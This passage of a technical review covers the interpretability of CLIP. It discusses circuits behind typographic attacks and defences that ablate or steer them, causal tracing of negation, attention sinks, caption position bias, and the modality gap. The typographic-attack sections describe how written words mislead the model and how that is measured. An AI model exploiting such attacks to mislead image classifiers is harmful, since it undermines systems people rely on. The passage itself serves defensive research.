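$$\mathrm{in}_v=\sum_{u}\big(i_{uv}\,r_u(x)+(1-i_{uv})\,r_u(\tilde x)\big)$$

where $r_u$ is what sender $u$ adds to the residual stream and $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the edge from $u$ to $v$ is in the circuit. Edges inside the circuit therefore carry information about the word and edges outside it don't. The program starts with every edge in the circuit and tries removing them in turn. If a removal hardly changes the score of the attacked class, the edge stays out.

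To defend the model, the team didn't cut the edges. For each sender, they computed the average difference $v_p$ between its outputs with and without text at each position $p$, and subtracted that direction from its output $h_p$ wherever it was present:

$$h_p\leftarrow h_p-\alpha\,\max\!\left(0,\frac{h_p\cdot v_p}{\lVert v_p\rVert^2}\right)v_p$$

The results below are for an OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 trained on the public DataComp dataset, averaged over attack words. "Attack success" is how often CLIP ranks the written class first.

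| Text style | Attack success | Accuracy, attacked images | Accuracy, ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large word | 39.1% → 2.8% | 34.7% → 50.0% | 57.0% → 55.8% |
| Many small words | 39.4% → 1.6% | 34.7% → 49.1% | 57.1% → 55.7% |
| Words around the border | 39.5% → 3.1% | 34.4% → 45.0% | 57.1% → 49.9% |

The team reports results at the strength $\alpha$ that reduces attack success by 90%, so the finding is the accompanying loss of ordinary accuracy, not the reduction itself. That loss is 1.2 to 1.4 points for the first two styles and 7.2 for text around the border. Preventing the wrong answer also doesn't fully restore accuracy under attack. With large text, the attack lowered accuracy by 22.3 points and steering recovered 15.3 of them.

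Żukowska and colleagues report controls with other components, which the two head-based studies do not. Steering the same number of random edges lowered attack success much less consistently. When the random edges came only from outside the circuit, attack success hardly fell unless general performance collapsed, and strong steering up to the middle layers raised it.

### Whether the methods agree

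No published comparison matches the components that these three methods select, and the available results suggest that the overlap is limited.

| | Hufe and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Żukowska and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP versions | OpenCLIP, ViT-B to ViT-bigG | OpenCLIP, ViT-B/16 to ViT-bigG/14 | OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 |
| Unit | attention head | attention head | edge between components |
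| Where they searched | all layers | last 20% of layers | all layers |
| Where it works | high scorers in the second half | searched layers only | early layers already suffice |
| Intervention | zero the output at the class token | class token attends only to itself | subtract a text direction at every position |
| Control with other components | none reported | none reported | random edges, and random edges outside the circuit |

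Hufe's top-ranked head in ViT-B is head 5 in layer 6, the seventh of 12 layers, so a search limited to the last 20% of layers cannot select it. Liu's circuit for ViT-B/16 lacks this head but defends slightly better than Hufe's. Written words may reach the class token by several routes, and either circuit may block enough of them. Alternatively, the late heads may carry most of the information about written words. Removing only Hufe's head, then only the late heads, then both would help distinguish these explanations.

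The bigger disagreement is about early layers. In Vi-CD, steering only the edges into early layers lowered attack success, whereas the heads that Hufe and colleagues found are all in the second half of the layers. Both results can be right because they concern different token positions. The patches may represent letters and words long before any head copies that information to the class token. The linear classifiers in the earlier study looked only at the class token, so they would not have detected information that was still only in the patches.

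There is also a less interesting explanation. Vi-CD computes a separate direction for each patch position, using images in which text placement follows a fixed scheme. In early layers, subtracting that direction may simply erase the visual traces of letters where the text usually appears, much as blurring does. Comparing with random edges doesn't rule this out, because that comparison doesn't show what the directions in the right edges represent. Testing the same directions on text in new positions could rule it out.

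### Circuits for object classes

Vi-CD also looks for the circuit behind a correct answer such as "zebra". Here, the second version of each image replaces the object with plausible background. The circuit keeps the edges that must carry information about the object for the model to still answer correctly. The team compared Vi-CD with two faster methods from language model research, which estimate each edge's importance from gradients. On both the OpenCLIP model and an ordinary ViT-B trained on ImageNet labels, Vi-CD's circuits were about ten times as sparse at similar accuracy. The most striking result, near-perfect accuracy with fewer than 10% of the edges, is for the ordinary ViT-B.

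The circuits for related classes overlap. In OpenCLIP, the circuit for Pembroke corgis shares more edges with the circuit for Cardigan corgis than with the one for revolvers. The revolver circuit is closest to the circuits for rifles.

Accuracy on a single class is a lenient test of faithfulness. The images all show zebras, so a circuit that always outputs "zebra" would score 100%. The team partly addresses this by merging the circuits of two classes and checking whether the merged circuit can distinguish them. The method also leaves out any evidence that CLIP takes from the savannah behind the zebra, because the background is the same in both versions of an image.

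Another experiment shows why random controls matter. Its benchmark measures how often CLIP matches an innocent image to a caption with weapon words inserted. Suppressing the circuits for three weapon classes lowered this rate from 11.68% to between 4.86% and 5.69%. Suppressing the same number of random edges lowered it to about 9%, so roughly two fifths of the improvement doesn't depend on finding the weapon circuits.

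By contrast, Jiang and colleagues traced high-norm tokens to only a few neurons, and intervening on those neurons yields a specific prediction about where the tokens will appear. Their experiment shows what creates the tokens but not how the encoder later uses the information the tokens collect, so the circuit covers a much narrower behaviour than recognising a zebra or reading a word.

### Changing the images

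If a circuit describes the model, different images of the same class should lead to roughly the same circuit. Żukowska and colleagues ran their search 20 times per class, each time with a new sample of 128 images. They measured overlap with the Jaccard similarity, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The similarity was typically between 0.6 and 0.8, which for two circuits of 200 edges each means sharing about 150 to 178. Two random circuits that each kept 30% of all edges would have a similarity of about 0.18.

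The circuits have a stable core, with 34.5% of edges appearing in at least nine out of ten runs for the same class. Edges that start at attention heads were the least stable, which makes it harder to identify the heads responsible. The overlap between runs grew steadily as the sample increased from 8 to 128 images. Some of the instability therefore comes from using too few images, but the team suspects that the model also has several partly overlapping ways to reach the same answer.

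A harder test is to try the same circuit on a different task. Hufe and colleagues chose their heads using printed words on ImageNet-100, and removing those heads improved accuracy on all six attack datasets they tested, including photographs of handwritten notes. The benefit varied a great deal. On pictures of aircraft with added text, ViT-bigG recovered 64% of the accuracy it had lost to the attack, but ViT-g recovered only 17%.

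For a medical model based on OpenCLIP's ViT-L, the team used one collection of skin photographs to select a new circuit. Labels written on the images had lowered the model's accuracy at recognising melanoma from 84.1% to 62.1%, and ablating the circuit raised it to 81.4%. On HAM10k, where the model must choose among seven diagnoses, ablating the same circuit recovered only 4.9 of the 16.2 percentage points lost.

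### What the circuits leave unexplained

On ImageNet-100, Hufe and colleagues' ablation recovers about 72% of the accuracy lost to the attack in four of the models and 60% in ViT-g. Some of the remaining loss comes from the added text covering part of the object rather than from the model reading it. Blurring the text gives a rough estimate of this loss, since a blurred word can't be read but still hides what is behind it. The ablated models fall short of the blurring baseline by only 1.7 points in ViT-B but by 10.8 in ViT-g, so much of the written word's influence in ViT-g probably bypasses the 29 ablated heads. The gap may understate that influence, because the text detector can miss words.

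The ablated models can also still read. When the task was to pick the word shown in a picture from a short list, ablation reduced ViT-B's accuracy from 55.5% to 25.0%, but ViT-H's only from 63.5% to 51.3%. The heads that make ViT-H vulnerable to typographic attacks are therefore only part of what it uses to recognise words. The search for these heads stopped once removing more of them no longer helped defend against the attack or reduced ordinary accuracy too much, so it was not designed to find the rest.

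## Tracing a caption through the text encoder

Activation patching is easier to set up for captions than for images. Adding a written word to a photograph changes many pixels, whereas two captions can differ in a single token. Any difference in the text encoder's activations then comes from that token, and the causal mask confines it to that token's position and later ones.

### Swapping states between two captions

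Quantmeyer, Mosteiro and Gatt (2024), in *How and where does CLIP process negation?*, used this method to follow the word "no". Their examples come from VALSE, a benchmark that pairs each image with a correct caption and an incorrect one, called the foil. The model passes if it scores the caption higher than the foil. For a picture of giraffes, the caption is "There are giraffes" and the foil is "There are no giraffes". In about half of the 505 examples, the negated sentence is the correct one.

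The two sentences need the same number of tokens, so the team added "some" to plural sentences without "no", as in "There are some giraffes". They left out 15 examples that didn't fit the pattern. The paper doesn't specify which CLIP checkpoint the team used, but the text encoder has 12 layers.

Let $S_c$ and $S_f$ be the image's similarity to the caption and to the foil, each a cosine multiplied by the logit scale. When the foil is the negated sentence, the team first runs it and stores the state at every layer and position. They then run the caption, but overwrite its state at one layer $l$ and position $p$ with the stored one, which gives a new similarity $S_c^{*l,p}$. The causal tracing effect is

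$$\mathrm{CTE}(l,p)=\frac{S_c-S_c^{*l,p}}{S_c-S_f}$$

Suppose the caption scores 26 and the foil 24. If overwriting one state lowers the caption's score to 25, the effect is 0.5, which means this state is enough to produce half the difference that "no" makes.

Two of these values are known before running the experiment. At layer 0, which holds the word embeddings, the sentences differ only at the negator's position, so swapping that state recreates the foil exactly and gives an effect of 1. After the last layer, CLIP uses only the end-of-text token, so swapping its state also gives 1. The experiment shows how the difference travels from the negator to the end-of-text token in the layers between.

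### The route of "no"

| Layers | Where the effect is, with the negation in the foil |
|---|---|
| 0–3 | almost entirely at the negator's position |
| 4–7 | about equally at the full stop and the end-of-text token |
| 8–12 | mostly at the end-of-text token |

The effect at the negator's position drops sharply at layer 4. No single position in the middle layers restores more than 60% of the difference, and Quantmeyer and colleagues conclude that the encoder combines information from several positions in those layers. The full stop means little by itself, but it comes after the whole sentence and can attend to every word in it.

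When the correct caption contains the negation, the first token of the subject also has an effect, most clearly in the middle layers. The team speculates that CLIP may process the subject more deeply because it has to search the entire image to confirm that something is absent. But the text encoder never receives the image, so it can't treat a sentence differently depending on whether it is true. The difference must come from the sentences in each half of the dataset or from the images used to measure the effect. One possible source is a group of examples that all have the caption "There are no people", which also distorted one of the paper's correlations.

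To find the heads involved, the team measured how much more attention each head gives to "no" than to the word in the same place in the other sentence. They took the largest difference over all attending positions and averaged it over the dataset. Only 8% of heads scored above 0.1, mostly in the early layers. Head 2 in layer 4, in which the full stop attends to the negator, scored highest. This fits the patching result, where the effect leaves the negator's position at the same layer.

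The team repeated the attention measurement on 554 sentences from CANNOT, a text dataset about negation, replacing "no" with "some" to make the counterparts. Layer 4, head 2 scored high again, but layer 2, head 1 scored higher.

Quantmeyer and colleagues didn't switch these heads off, so the evidence that the heads move the negation is indirect. They also didn't compare negation with other words. Information about any changed word has to reach the end-of-text token to affect the score, so replacing "brown" with "black" might produce much the same table. They acknowledge that the degree of localisation is hard to interpret without results from other tasks.

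*Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026) patched activations in a language model with a similar design and found that negation had the most influence around layers 4 and 5. The similar depth is suggestive, but the study measured the language model's sensitivity to negation, not a caption's similarity to an image.

*The Effect of Negation on CLIP in Medical Imaging* (2025) sets each of the 96 heads in a text encoder to zero in turn and measures how the similarity between an image and a negated prompt changes. It does this for CheXagent, a chest X-ray model, and for two fine-tuned CLIP models. A large change doesn't by itself show that a head processes negation, since zeroing the head might change the similarity for "pneumonia" just as much as for "no pneumonia". The difference between those two changes would be better evidence.

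### Doubts about the benchmark

CLIP chose the correct caption over the foil in 68.6% of the adjusted VALSE examples, where guessing would give 50%. To study successful processing, Quantmeyer and colleagues averaged the patching results over the examples in which the correct caption's logit was more than 1 higher than the foil's. With a logit scale of 100, that is a difference of 0.01 in cosine similarity, but only 153 of the 490 examples met the condition. The foil's logit was higher by at least 1 in another 42, and the remaining 295 fell between the two thresholds.

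The heads' attention to "no" was about the same in examples CLIP got right and wrong, so it can't explain the failures. The size of the subject in the image explains some of them. It correlated with CLIP's lead at 0.32, and accuracy reached 85% after the team excluded images with small subjects (43% of those tested). If CLIP barely detects a giraffe in the image, it has little basis for preferring "There are giraffes", however well it processes "no".

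Caption length was a less likely cause of the errors. Longer captions that differ by one word have more similar embeddings, which makes them harder to tell apart, but restricting the test to short captions didn't meaningfully improve accuracy.

The team concludes that such features weaken VALSE as a test of linguistic understanding, but notes that none of the correlations is high. It also warns that causal tracing suits behaviour a model shows reliably. If "no" barely changes an example's score, a patched state has nothing to restore, so the method can't compare successes with failures.

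### What the end-of-text token attends to

By layer 8 the effect of "no" is mostly at the end-of-text token. Lee and Choi (2026), in *CLIP Tricks You*, examined this token's attention in the last layer of CLIP ViT-L/14's text encoder on instructions such as "Please segment the player wearing green cleats". On average, 0.68 of its attention went to the start token, 0.15 to instruction words such as "please" and only 0.14 to the words that describe the object.

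They call this an attention sink and conclude that it keeps the end-of-text token from capturing meaning. But attention weights alone can't establish that. The output of a head at the end-of-text token, before its final linear map, is

$$o=\alpha_0v_0+\sum_{i\geq1}\alpha_iv_i$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the attention to token $i$, $v_i$ is the vector the head copies from it, and token 0 is the start token. Under the causal mask the start token can attend only to itself, so $v_0$ is the same for every caption. A head that attends to it adds a multiple of a fixed vector, which may simply be how the head does very little when it has nothing useful to add. If $v_0$ has a length of 0.1 and the other vectors have a length of 1, an attention of 0.68 contributes 0.068, while the remaining 0.32 can contribute up to 0.32.

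The last layer is also late to look for a word's effect on the end-of-text token. In Quantmeyer and colleagues' experiment, most of the effect of "no" had reached that token four layers earlier. If the effects of other words arrive about as early, the token doesn't have to attend to those words again in the last layer.

*Padding Tone* (2025) offers evidence that the end-of-text token holds most of a caption's meaning. It used two Stable Diffusion models, which generate images from text using CLIP's text encoder, to generate images from that token's state alone. CLIP's score for how well the images matched the prompt fell from 0.33 to 0.31 in Stable Diffusion 2 and from 0.34 to 0.30 in SDXL. Such scores vary within a narrow range, so the loss in SDXL may be noticeable, but the scores could not have stayed so close if the token held little meaning.

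Lee and Choi also use the sink to explain why image patches on the described object tend to have low similarity to the caption. But TraceCLIP found the same mismatch with plain object names, and Lee and Choi note that CLIP's training would explain it without a sink.

An analyst could find out which words the token uses by blocking its attention to each word in turn and measuring how far the caption embedding moves. *Grad-ECLIP* (2025) instead uses gradients, which take less computation, to explain which words and image regions contribute to a match between an image and a caption. Gradients estimate the effect of small changes, so they too need checking against interventions.

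### A bias towards early text

Changing the caption gives more direct evidence about which parts of it matter. In *CLIP Is Shortsighted*, Lavoie, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) tested ViT-B/16 versions of OpenAI's CLIP, OpenCLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP 2 on DOCCI, a set of images with long descriptions. They kept only the first two sentences of each description, which averaged about 47 tokens, well within CLIP's limit of 77. They then put one to five copies of "This is a photo." in front, which pushes the informative words to later positions without adding information. All four models became less accurate at matching images to captions, and the SigLIP models lost much more accuracy than the others.

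Normal captions don't contain five copies of the same sentence, so part of the drop may come from the odd text. A second test avoids this problem by swapping the two original sentences. Accuracy on DOCCI fell in all four models, by up to 8.5 points for SigLIP 2. On Urban1k, a set of street scenes, the accuracy of OpenAI's CLIP barely changed, by +0.1 and −1.3 points in the two directions of retrieval. The strength of the bias therefore varies across models and datasets. The causal mask can't be its only cause, because the SigLIP text encoders don't have one.

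Lavoie and colleagues blame the training data, where most captions are a single sentence, so the encoder is rarely trained on later positions. Training on longer captions doesn't solve the problem, because long descriptions usually open with a summary of the whole image, and a model can do well by matching that sentence alone. Long-CLIP, a version of OpenAI's CLIP fine-tuned for up to 248 tokens, still lost 9.7 points on DOCCI when the first and fourth sentences were swapped, and 17.1 when the first was removed.

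The team's version, DeBias-CLIP, trains on the full descriptions and a second caption for each image. The second caption leaves out the summary, contains a random selection of the other sentences and often starts at a later position. With this training, the drop in performance from moving the first sentence shrank to 3.5 points.

Attention in the last layer shows a similar pattern. In Long-CLIP, the end-of-text token's raw attention scores decline steadily beyond the first ten or so positions, while in DeBias-CLIP they stay much flatter. This comparison leaves out the start token, which receives 0.35 to 0.40 of the attention. That is well below Lee and Choi's 0.68, but the models differ, and DOCCI descriptions average about 140 tokens, so attention is divided among many more words than in a short instruction.

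The bias doesn't depend on how the end-of-text token collects information in its last step. When Lavoie and colleagues trained Long-CLIP to average all token states instead of using that token, moving the first sentence still lowered the score by 11.0 points, compared with 10.4 for the usual design. Flatter attention in DeBias-CLIP may therefore be a result of better training on later text rather than the cause of the model's improvement.

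### When an image generator reads the text encoder

Some of the best-known causal evidence about CLIP's text encoder comes from its use in image generators. In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) studied Stable Diffusion v1.4, which uses the text encoder of OpenAI's ViT-L/14. They wrote over a thousand prompts about objects, artistic styles, colours and actions, such as "airplane in the style of van gogh". For each prompt, they added noise to the word embeddings of the attribute, here "van gogh", and restored the clean output of one attention or MLP layer. They then generated an image and used CLIP to score how well it matched the original prompt.

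Only the first self-attention layer, at the last token of the attribute's name, reliably restored the image. This was true for all four attributes. The location was the same in the larger ViT-H text encoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1.

The team counted a layer as causal only if its images scored above a threshold, so whether this state is the only causal one depends on that threshold. They set the threshold using people's judgements of images from ten prompts per attribute.

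A second experiment supports the location. The team edited the output matrix $W$ of the first attention layer so that it would treat one phrase as another, for example "Van Gogh" as a plain "painting". The new matrix minimises

$$\sum_i\lVert Wk_i-v_i\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert W-W'\rVert^2$$

where $k_i$ is what the matrix receives at the last token of the old phrase, $v_i$ is what it should output, and the second term keeps $W$ close to the original matrix $W'$. After the team removed the styles of 50 artists at once, the average match between the images and the artists' names fell from 0.29 to 0.21. The same edit in later attention layers had no such effect.

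This layer seems to pass on what a particular name refers to, a narrower role than storing knowledge about visual attributes, which is how Basu and colleagues describe it. After their edit for Van Gogh, the prompt "Starry night painting" could still produce his style, and after they replaced the Eiffel Tower with the Taj Mahal, the tower still appeared in scenes of Paris. The generator and other prompts can thus still supply the style or object. Restoring the layer may work because it is the first to read the clean name, and its output then brings a copy of that name back into the noisy run.

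The result may not hold for CLIP's own image-caption matching, which uses only the encoder's end-of-text token. Stable Diffusion receives the states of all the tokens, so information at "gogh" can reach the image directly. In CLIP, that information affects the match only if a later attention head moves it to the end-of-text token. The two studies also patch different parts of the encoder. Quantmeyer and colleagues swap a token's whole state, including what all earlier layers added, whereas Basu and colleagues restore the output of a single layer. To compare the results, an analyst would have to repeat Basu and colleagues' experiment with the caption embedding as the output.

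Other work on image generators also finds information outside the end-of-text token. *Follow the Flow* (2025) generates images from some of a prompt's token states while masking the rest. In one example, the tokenizer splits "pelican" into "pe", "lic" and "an", and only the state at "lic" produces a pelican. *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* (2026) took 230,000 tokens from MS-COCO captions and compared each one's state with average states for the same token at known positions. This identified the exact position of most tokens in all three text encoders tested. The token states therefore still encode a caption's word order, but this doesn't show that a generator uses it or that CLIP's caption embedding preserves it. The caption embedding often fails to capture which attribute belongs to which object.

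### Neurons, heads and sparse features

There is much less evidence about the internal parts of the text encoder than about those of the image encoder. Gandelsman and colleagues described individual image-encoder neurons in words, and *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) analysed every attention head in the image encoder to find those that reduce performance. No comparable catalogue of neurons or heads seems to exist for the text encoder. The heads that attend to "no" are among the few with a proposed role, which is based on their attention weights.

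Researchers did train sparse autoencoders on text encoders in 2025, but mainly to control image generators.

| Study | Where the SAE reads | Use |
|---|---|---|
| *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) | each token's state inside the text encoder | removing concepts from images |
| *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) | end-of-text token, second-to-last layer | reducing gender bias in images |
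| *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) | each token's state, second-to-last layer | steering images towards an attribute |

The gender-bias study comes closest to CLIP's own readout because it uses the end-of-text token. For Stable Diffusion 1.x, its SAE keeps 32 features active from a dictionary 32 times as wide as the token's state. But the SAE's input is the state before the last layer, and the study tests whether the generated images change. A feature that makes a generator draw more women may have a different effect, or almost none, on the similarity between a caption and a photograph.

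Like the image encoder, the text encoder builds its output by addition, so an analyst could split a caption embedding into a contribution from each head and token, as Gandelsman and colleagues did for images, and use photographs instead of captions to describe what each head adds. This would also show how much the start token contributes in the last layer, which the attention weight of 0.68 does not measure.

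## Measuring the gap between image and text embeddings

Image and caption embeddings lie in separate regions of the joint space. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, named this separation the modality gap. They measured it as the distance between two averages:

$$\lVert\Delta\rVert=\lVert\mu_x-\mu_y\rVert,\qquad \mu_x=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i,\quad \mu_y=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i$$

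where $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the image and caption embeddings, scaled to length 1. For 5,000 pairs from MS-COCO, OpenAI's CLIP has a gap of 0.82. The largest possible value is 2.

Papers use different versions of this measure, so their numbers can't be compared directly. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Yi, Douady and Chen, 2025) measures the angle between the two averages, which is 71 to 75 degrees for CLIP's ViT-B/32 on three classification datasets. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (Sato, Kiyama and colleagues, 2026) squares the distance, so a distance of 0.82 becomes 0.67. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe, 2024) also includes a square in its formula but gives the range as 0 to 2, which fits the unsquared distance.

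### What the distance leaves out

Multiplying out the square shows what goes into the gap:

$$\lVert\mu_x-\mu_y\rVert^2=\mu_x\cdot\mu_x+\mu_y\cdot\mu_y-2\,\mu_x\cdot\mu_y$$

The squared distance between the mean image embedding and the mean caption embedding is the average cosine between two images, plus the average between two captions, minus twice the average between an image and a caption. Averages of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.16 would give a distance of 0.82. If both sets spread out until the averages were 0.1, 0.1 and 0.03, the distance would fall to 0.37, although the angle between the two means would stay at about 72 degrees. The distance can therefore shrink just because the embeddings in each set are more spread out.

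The distance also reveals little about how individual images differ from their captions. In *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics*, Grassucci, Cicchetti and colleagues (2026) trained a CLIP-style model with a gap of 0.47 on MS-COCO. Its matching images and captions are 1.15 apart on average, so the vector shared by all pairs accounts for only about a sixth of the squared distance between an image and its caption. The rest of the difference points in different directions for different pairs. The paper notes that the distance hardly varies between pairs and treats the gap as one constant vector, but if every image differed from its caption by the same vector, the pairs would be 0.47 apart too.

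Char and colleagues found that larger text encoders spread embeddings more evenly over the sphere but leave matching image-text pairs less well aligned.

To measure overlap, Fahim and colleagues train a linear classifier to tell image embeddings from caption embeddings and test it on held-out examples. An accuracy of 50% means the classifier can't separate them. Accuracy can be high even when the gap is small, if neither set varies much in the direction of the gap.

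Sharma and Saxena (2026), in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, pooled image and caption embeddings from SigLIP and OpenAI's CLIP models and found the direction along which the pool varies most. This direction accounted for between 94.4% and 99.9% of the squared distance between the image and caption means, and position along it separated images from captions perfectly. The difference between two means is always a single vector, so calling the separation approximately rank-one, as they do, is less informative than their finding that this vector nearly coincides with the direction of greatest variation on different datasets.

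### Adding a constant to every caption

A gap this large seems as if it should ruin CLIP's comparisons, but a constant difference has no effect on some of them. Suppose someone adds the same vector $d$ to every caption embedding. The score of image $x_i$ with caption $y_j$ becomes

$$x_i\cdot(y_j+d)=x_i\cdot y_j+x_i\cdot d$$

The extra term varies with the image but not the caption, so it can change how images rank for a given caption, but not how captions rank for a given image. The following example uses $d=(-0.5,\,0.7)$.

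| | Caption A (1, 0) | Caption B (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Image 1 (0.8, 0.6) | 0.80 → 0.82 | 0.60 → 0.62 |
| Image 2 (0.6, 0.8) | 0.60 → 0.86 | 0.80 → 1.06 |

Each image still prefers the same caption by the same 0.20. But caption A, which matched image 1 better, now matches image 2 better.

Scaling the shifted captions back to length 1 removes the guarantee for images as well. Shifted caption A has a length of 0.86 and shifted caption B has a length of 1.77, so after scaling, image 2 scores 1.00 with A and 0.60 with B, and its highest-scoring caption changes to A.

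The same algebra shows why training may not close the gap. If $x_i\cdot d$ is the same for every image, adding $d$ to every text embedding raises all the cosines equally, which leaves CLIP's loss unchanged. SigLIP's learned offset can cancel such a constant, which may be why SigLIP has a gap too.

Real gaps are not perfectly neutral in this way. Sharma and Saxena subtracted the average image embedding's component along the gap direction from every image embedding. This preserves the ranking of classes only if all class captions have the same component along that direction, and it changed 27% of the predictions.

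### Narrow cones before training

Liang and colleagues found that the gap begins before training. Embeddings from a randomly initialised ResNet have an average pairwise cosine similarity of 0.99, so they all lie in a narrow cone. The cone appears even when the inputs are random noise. In small test networks, the effect almost disappeared without non-linear activation functions. When the team randomly initialised the same network 25 times and fed it the same data, each version put its embeddings in a different cone. CLIP's two encoders therefore start with their embeddings in different cones, and would do so even if both processed images.

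To find out why training doesn't bring image and text embeddings together, the team shifted the finished embeddings towards each other and recalculated the loss. At CLIP's final temperature of 0.01, the original gap of 0.82 gave the lowest loss. At higher temperatures, closing the gap lowered the loss. This test moves all the embeddings along one line, so other arrangements might give a lower loss.

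In a more direct experiment, the team trained small models from scratch on MS-COCO at the same temperature. With ordinary initial weights, the gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30. When the team first rotated the caption embeddings to overlap with the image embeddings, the gap grew from 0.04 to 0.75. Initialisation therefore affects the size of the final gap, but the loss can create a large gap even when the embeddings start out overlapping.

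### Two encoders for the same kind of input

Fahim and colleagues removed the difference between images and text by training two image encoders on 2,048 pairs of identical images. They aligned the two sets of embeddings before training. During training, the loss fell to zero. The distance between the two encoders' mean embeddings rose only from 0 to 0.06, but a linear classifier could now tell their outputs apart perfectly. They conclude that the contrastive loss creates the gap and propose calling it a contrastive gap.

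The experiment shows that the loss doesn't make the two sets overlap. It is weak evidence about the gap in CLIP, because the experiment's gap of 0.06 is less than a tenth of CLIP's 0.82.

The gap also depends on the number of embedding dimensions. With three-dimensional embeddings, training on real image-caption pairs closed the gap. Fine-tuning OpenAI's ViT-B/32 with the usual loss and smaller output spaces produced a gap of 0.10 in 32 dimensions, 0.31 in 64 and 0.66 in 128.

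They attribute the gap to embeddings that use too little of the space, and tested this by adding terms to the loss. One addition, which spreads out images and captions separately and pulls matching pairs together, cut the gap in 128 dimensions from 0.66 to 0.08. Another also pushed images away from captions that don't match them. It spread the embeddings more evenly but left a larger gap of 0.14, so better spread can't fully explain the reduction. The term that pulls pairs together may account for much of it.

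### Captions, temperature and mismatched pairs

Other explanations focus on the data. A caption usually mentions only some of what its image shows, and Schrodi and colleagues argued at ICLR 2025 that this information imbalance causes the gap. If a photograph shows a dog, a sofa and a lamp, the image encoder can't determine which of them the caption will mention. Fahim and colleagues used identical images, which have no such imbalance, so the imbalance can't explain the slight separation they found. It could still explain why CLIP's gap is so large.

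Yaras and colleagues examined the roles of temperature and mismatched pairs. Liang and colleagues had already simulated mismatches with six pairs on a three-dimensional sphere. A low temperature favoured a gap when two of the pairs were mismatched, but not when all six were matched.

Yaras and colleagues suggest fixing the temperature instead of letting the model learn it as one way to reduce the gap. In Grassucci and colleagues' comparison, this reduced the gap from 0.47 to 0.12 on MS-COCO and from 0.86 to 0.14 on CIFAR-10, but increased it from 0.20 to 0.24 on a dataset of written and spoken digits with text labels.

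### The theories of 2025 and 2026

Yi and colleagues asked which arrangement of embeddings minimises the loss. They prove that with unlimited data and encoders that can produce any arrangement, the best one places every image at the same point as its caption and spreads the pairs evenly over the sphere, so there is no gap. The best arrangement still has no gap when the images and the captions must each stay in a cone of fixed width. A gap remains only when images and captions are confined to different hyperplanes, and it then equals the smallest angle that the hyperplanes can form.

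They conclude that the gap is caused by dimension collapse, in which each encoder uses only some of the available dimensions, rather than by the cone effect. On MS-COCO, both sets of ViT-B/32 embeddings leave some dimensions unused, and the two sets share an estimated 212 dimensions. The remaining dimensions could hold features active for only images or only captions.

But the proof assumes that the hyperplanes can't come closer than some minimum angle. It doesn't explain why the encoders should settle in different subspaces or why the angle should be around 70 degrees. It is also about the best possible arrangement, while Liang and colleagues describe the arrangement training reaches from a particular starting point. The cones present at initialization could still be one reason training never reaches the best one.

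In *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (July 2026), Mager, Nassar and Hansen explain how the same loss could close the gap in theory and open it in practice. They gave two encoders identical initial weights and trained them to match different distortions of the same handwritten digit. A gap of 0.75 opened at a temperature of 0.01. At 0.09 it was only 0.07, and higher temperatures changed it little.

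They argue that the gap depends on errors the encoders can't eliminate. Suppose that one image scores 0.02 higher with a wrong caption than with its own, while another prefers its own caption by 0.05. If each has only those two captions to choose from, the losses at a temperature of 0.01 are

$$\log(1+e^{2})+\log(1+e^{-5})\approx2.13$$

Halving both differences lowers the total loss to 1.39, because the error adds less to the loss and the correct answer still adds little. At a temperature of 0.1, halving them raises the total from 1.27 to 1.32. At a low temperature, a model that makes errors can therefore reduce its loss by bringing its similarities closer together.

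This doesn't fully explain the gap. The similarities could bunch together at 0.95 instead of 0.25, with images and captions in one shared cone, and the loss would be the same. Mager and colleagues need further assumptions to derive two separate clusters from similar scores.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

Most of these explanations are compatible. Random initial weights put the encoders in different cones, and at a low temperature, training does little to bring them together while the model still ranks some pairs wrongly. Captions that are mismatched or leave out too much would cause such errors. This would also explain why Fahim and colleagues, whose model had reached zero loss and so had no errors left, found a much smaller gap than Mager and colleagues. The two experiments also differed in their data and number of dimensions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

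Researchers still disagree about whether missing information causes a gap by itself or only through the errors it produces. One test would be to train a model on captions that identify each image uniquely but leave out most of its content, such as a different invented name for every photograph. The model could still learn to rank every training pair correctly. A large gap at a low temperature would then show that missing information is enough to cause one, while a gap that stayed near 0.06 would suggest that errors are the better explanation. Repeating the test with mismatched pairs, several temperatures and aligned starting embeddings would show how much each factor adds to the gap.

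### Closing the gap in a trained model

Liang and colleagues shifted the embeddings of OpenAI's ViT-B/16 to find the gap that gave the best accuracy on each of five datasets. The best gap was larger than the original on three datasets and smaller on two. Most improvements were under one percentage point, and the largest was from 54.1% to 56.5% on satellite images. Choosing the best of many shifts will usually produce some improvement, so the small gains are weak evidence that changing the gap helps.

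Sato and colleagues explain why larger shifts do damage. They subtract $\alpha\Delta$ from every image and add it to every caption. Before the vectors are scaled back to length 1, the score of image $x$ with class caption $t_c$ is

$$x\cdot t_c+\alpha\,x\cdot\Delta-\alpha\,\Delta\cdot t_c-\alpha^2\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$$

For a given image, only the third term changes the ranking of the classes. It comes from shifting the image embeddings and gives each class a bonus or penalty that doesn't depend on the image.

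Across ten datasets, accuracy with ViT-B/32 rose slightly with small shifts and fell with larger ones. At $\alpha=0.5$, where the two means coincide before rescaling, classes with larger bonuses tended to gain more predictions (average rank correlation 0.80). In the settings with the lowest accuracy, 33,804 correct answers became wrong. On average, five classes received 67% of a dataset's new errors.

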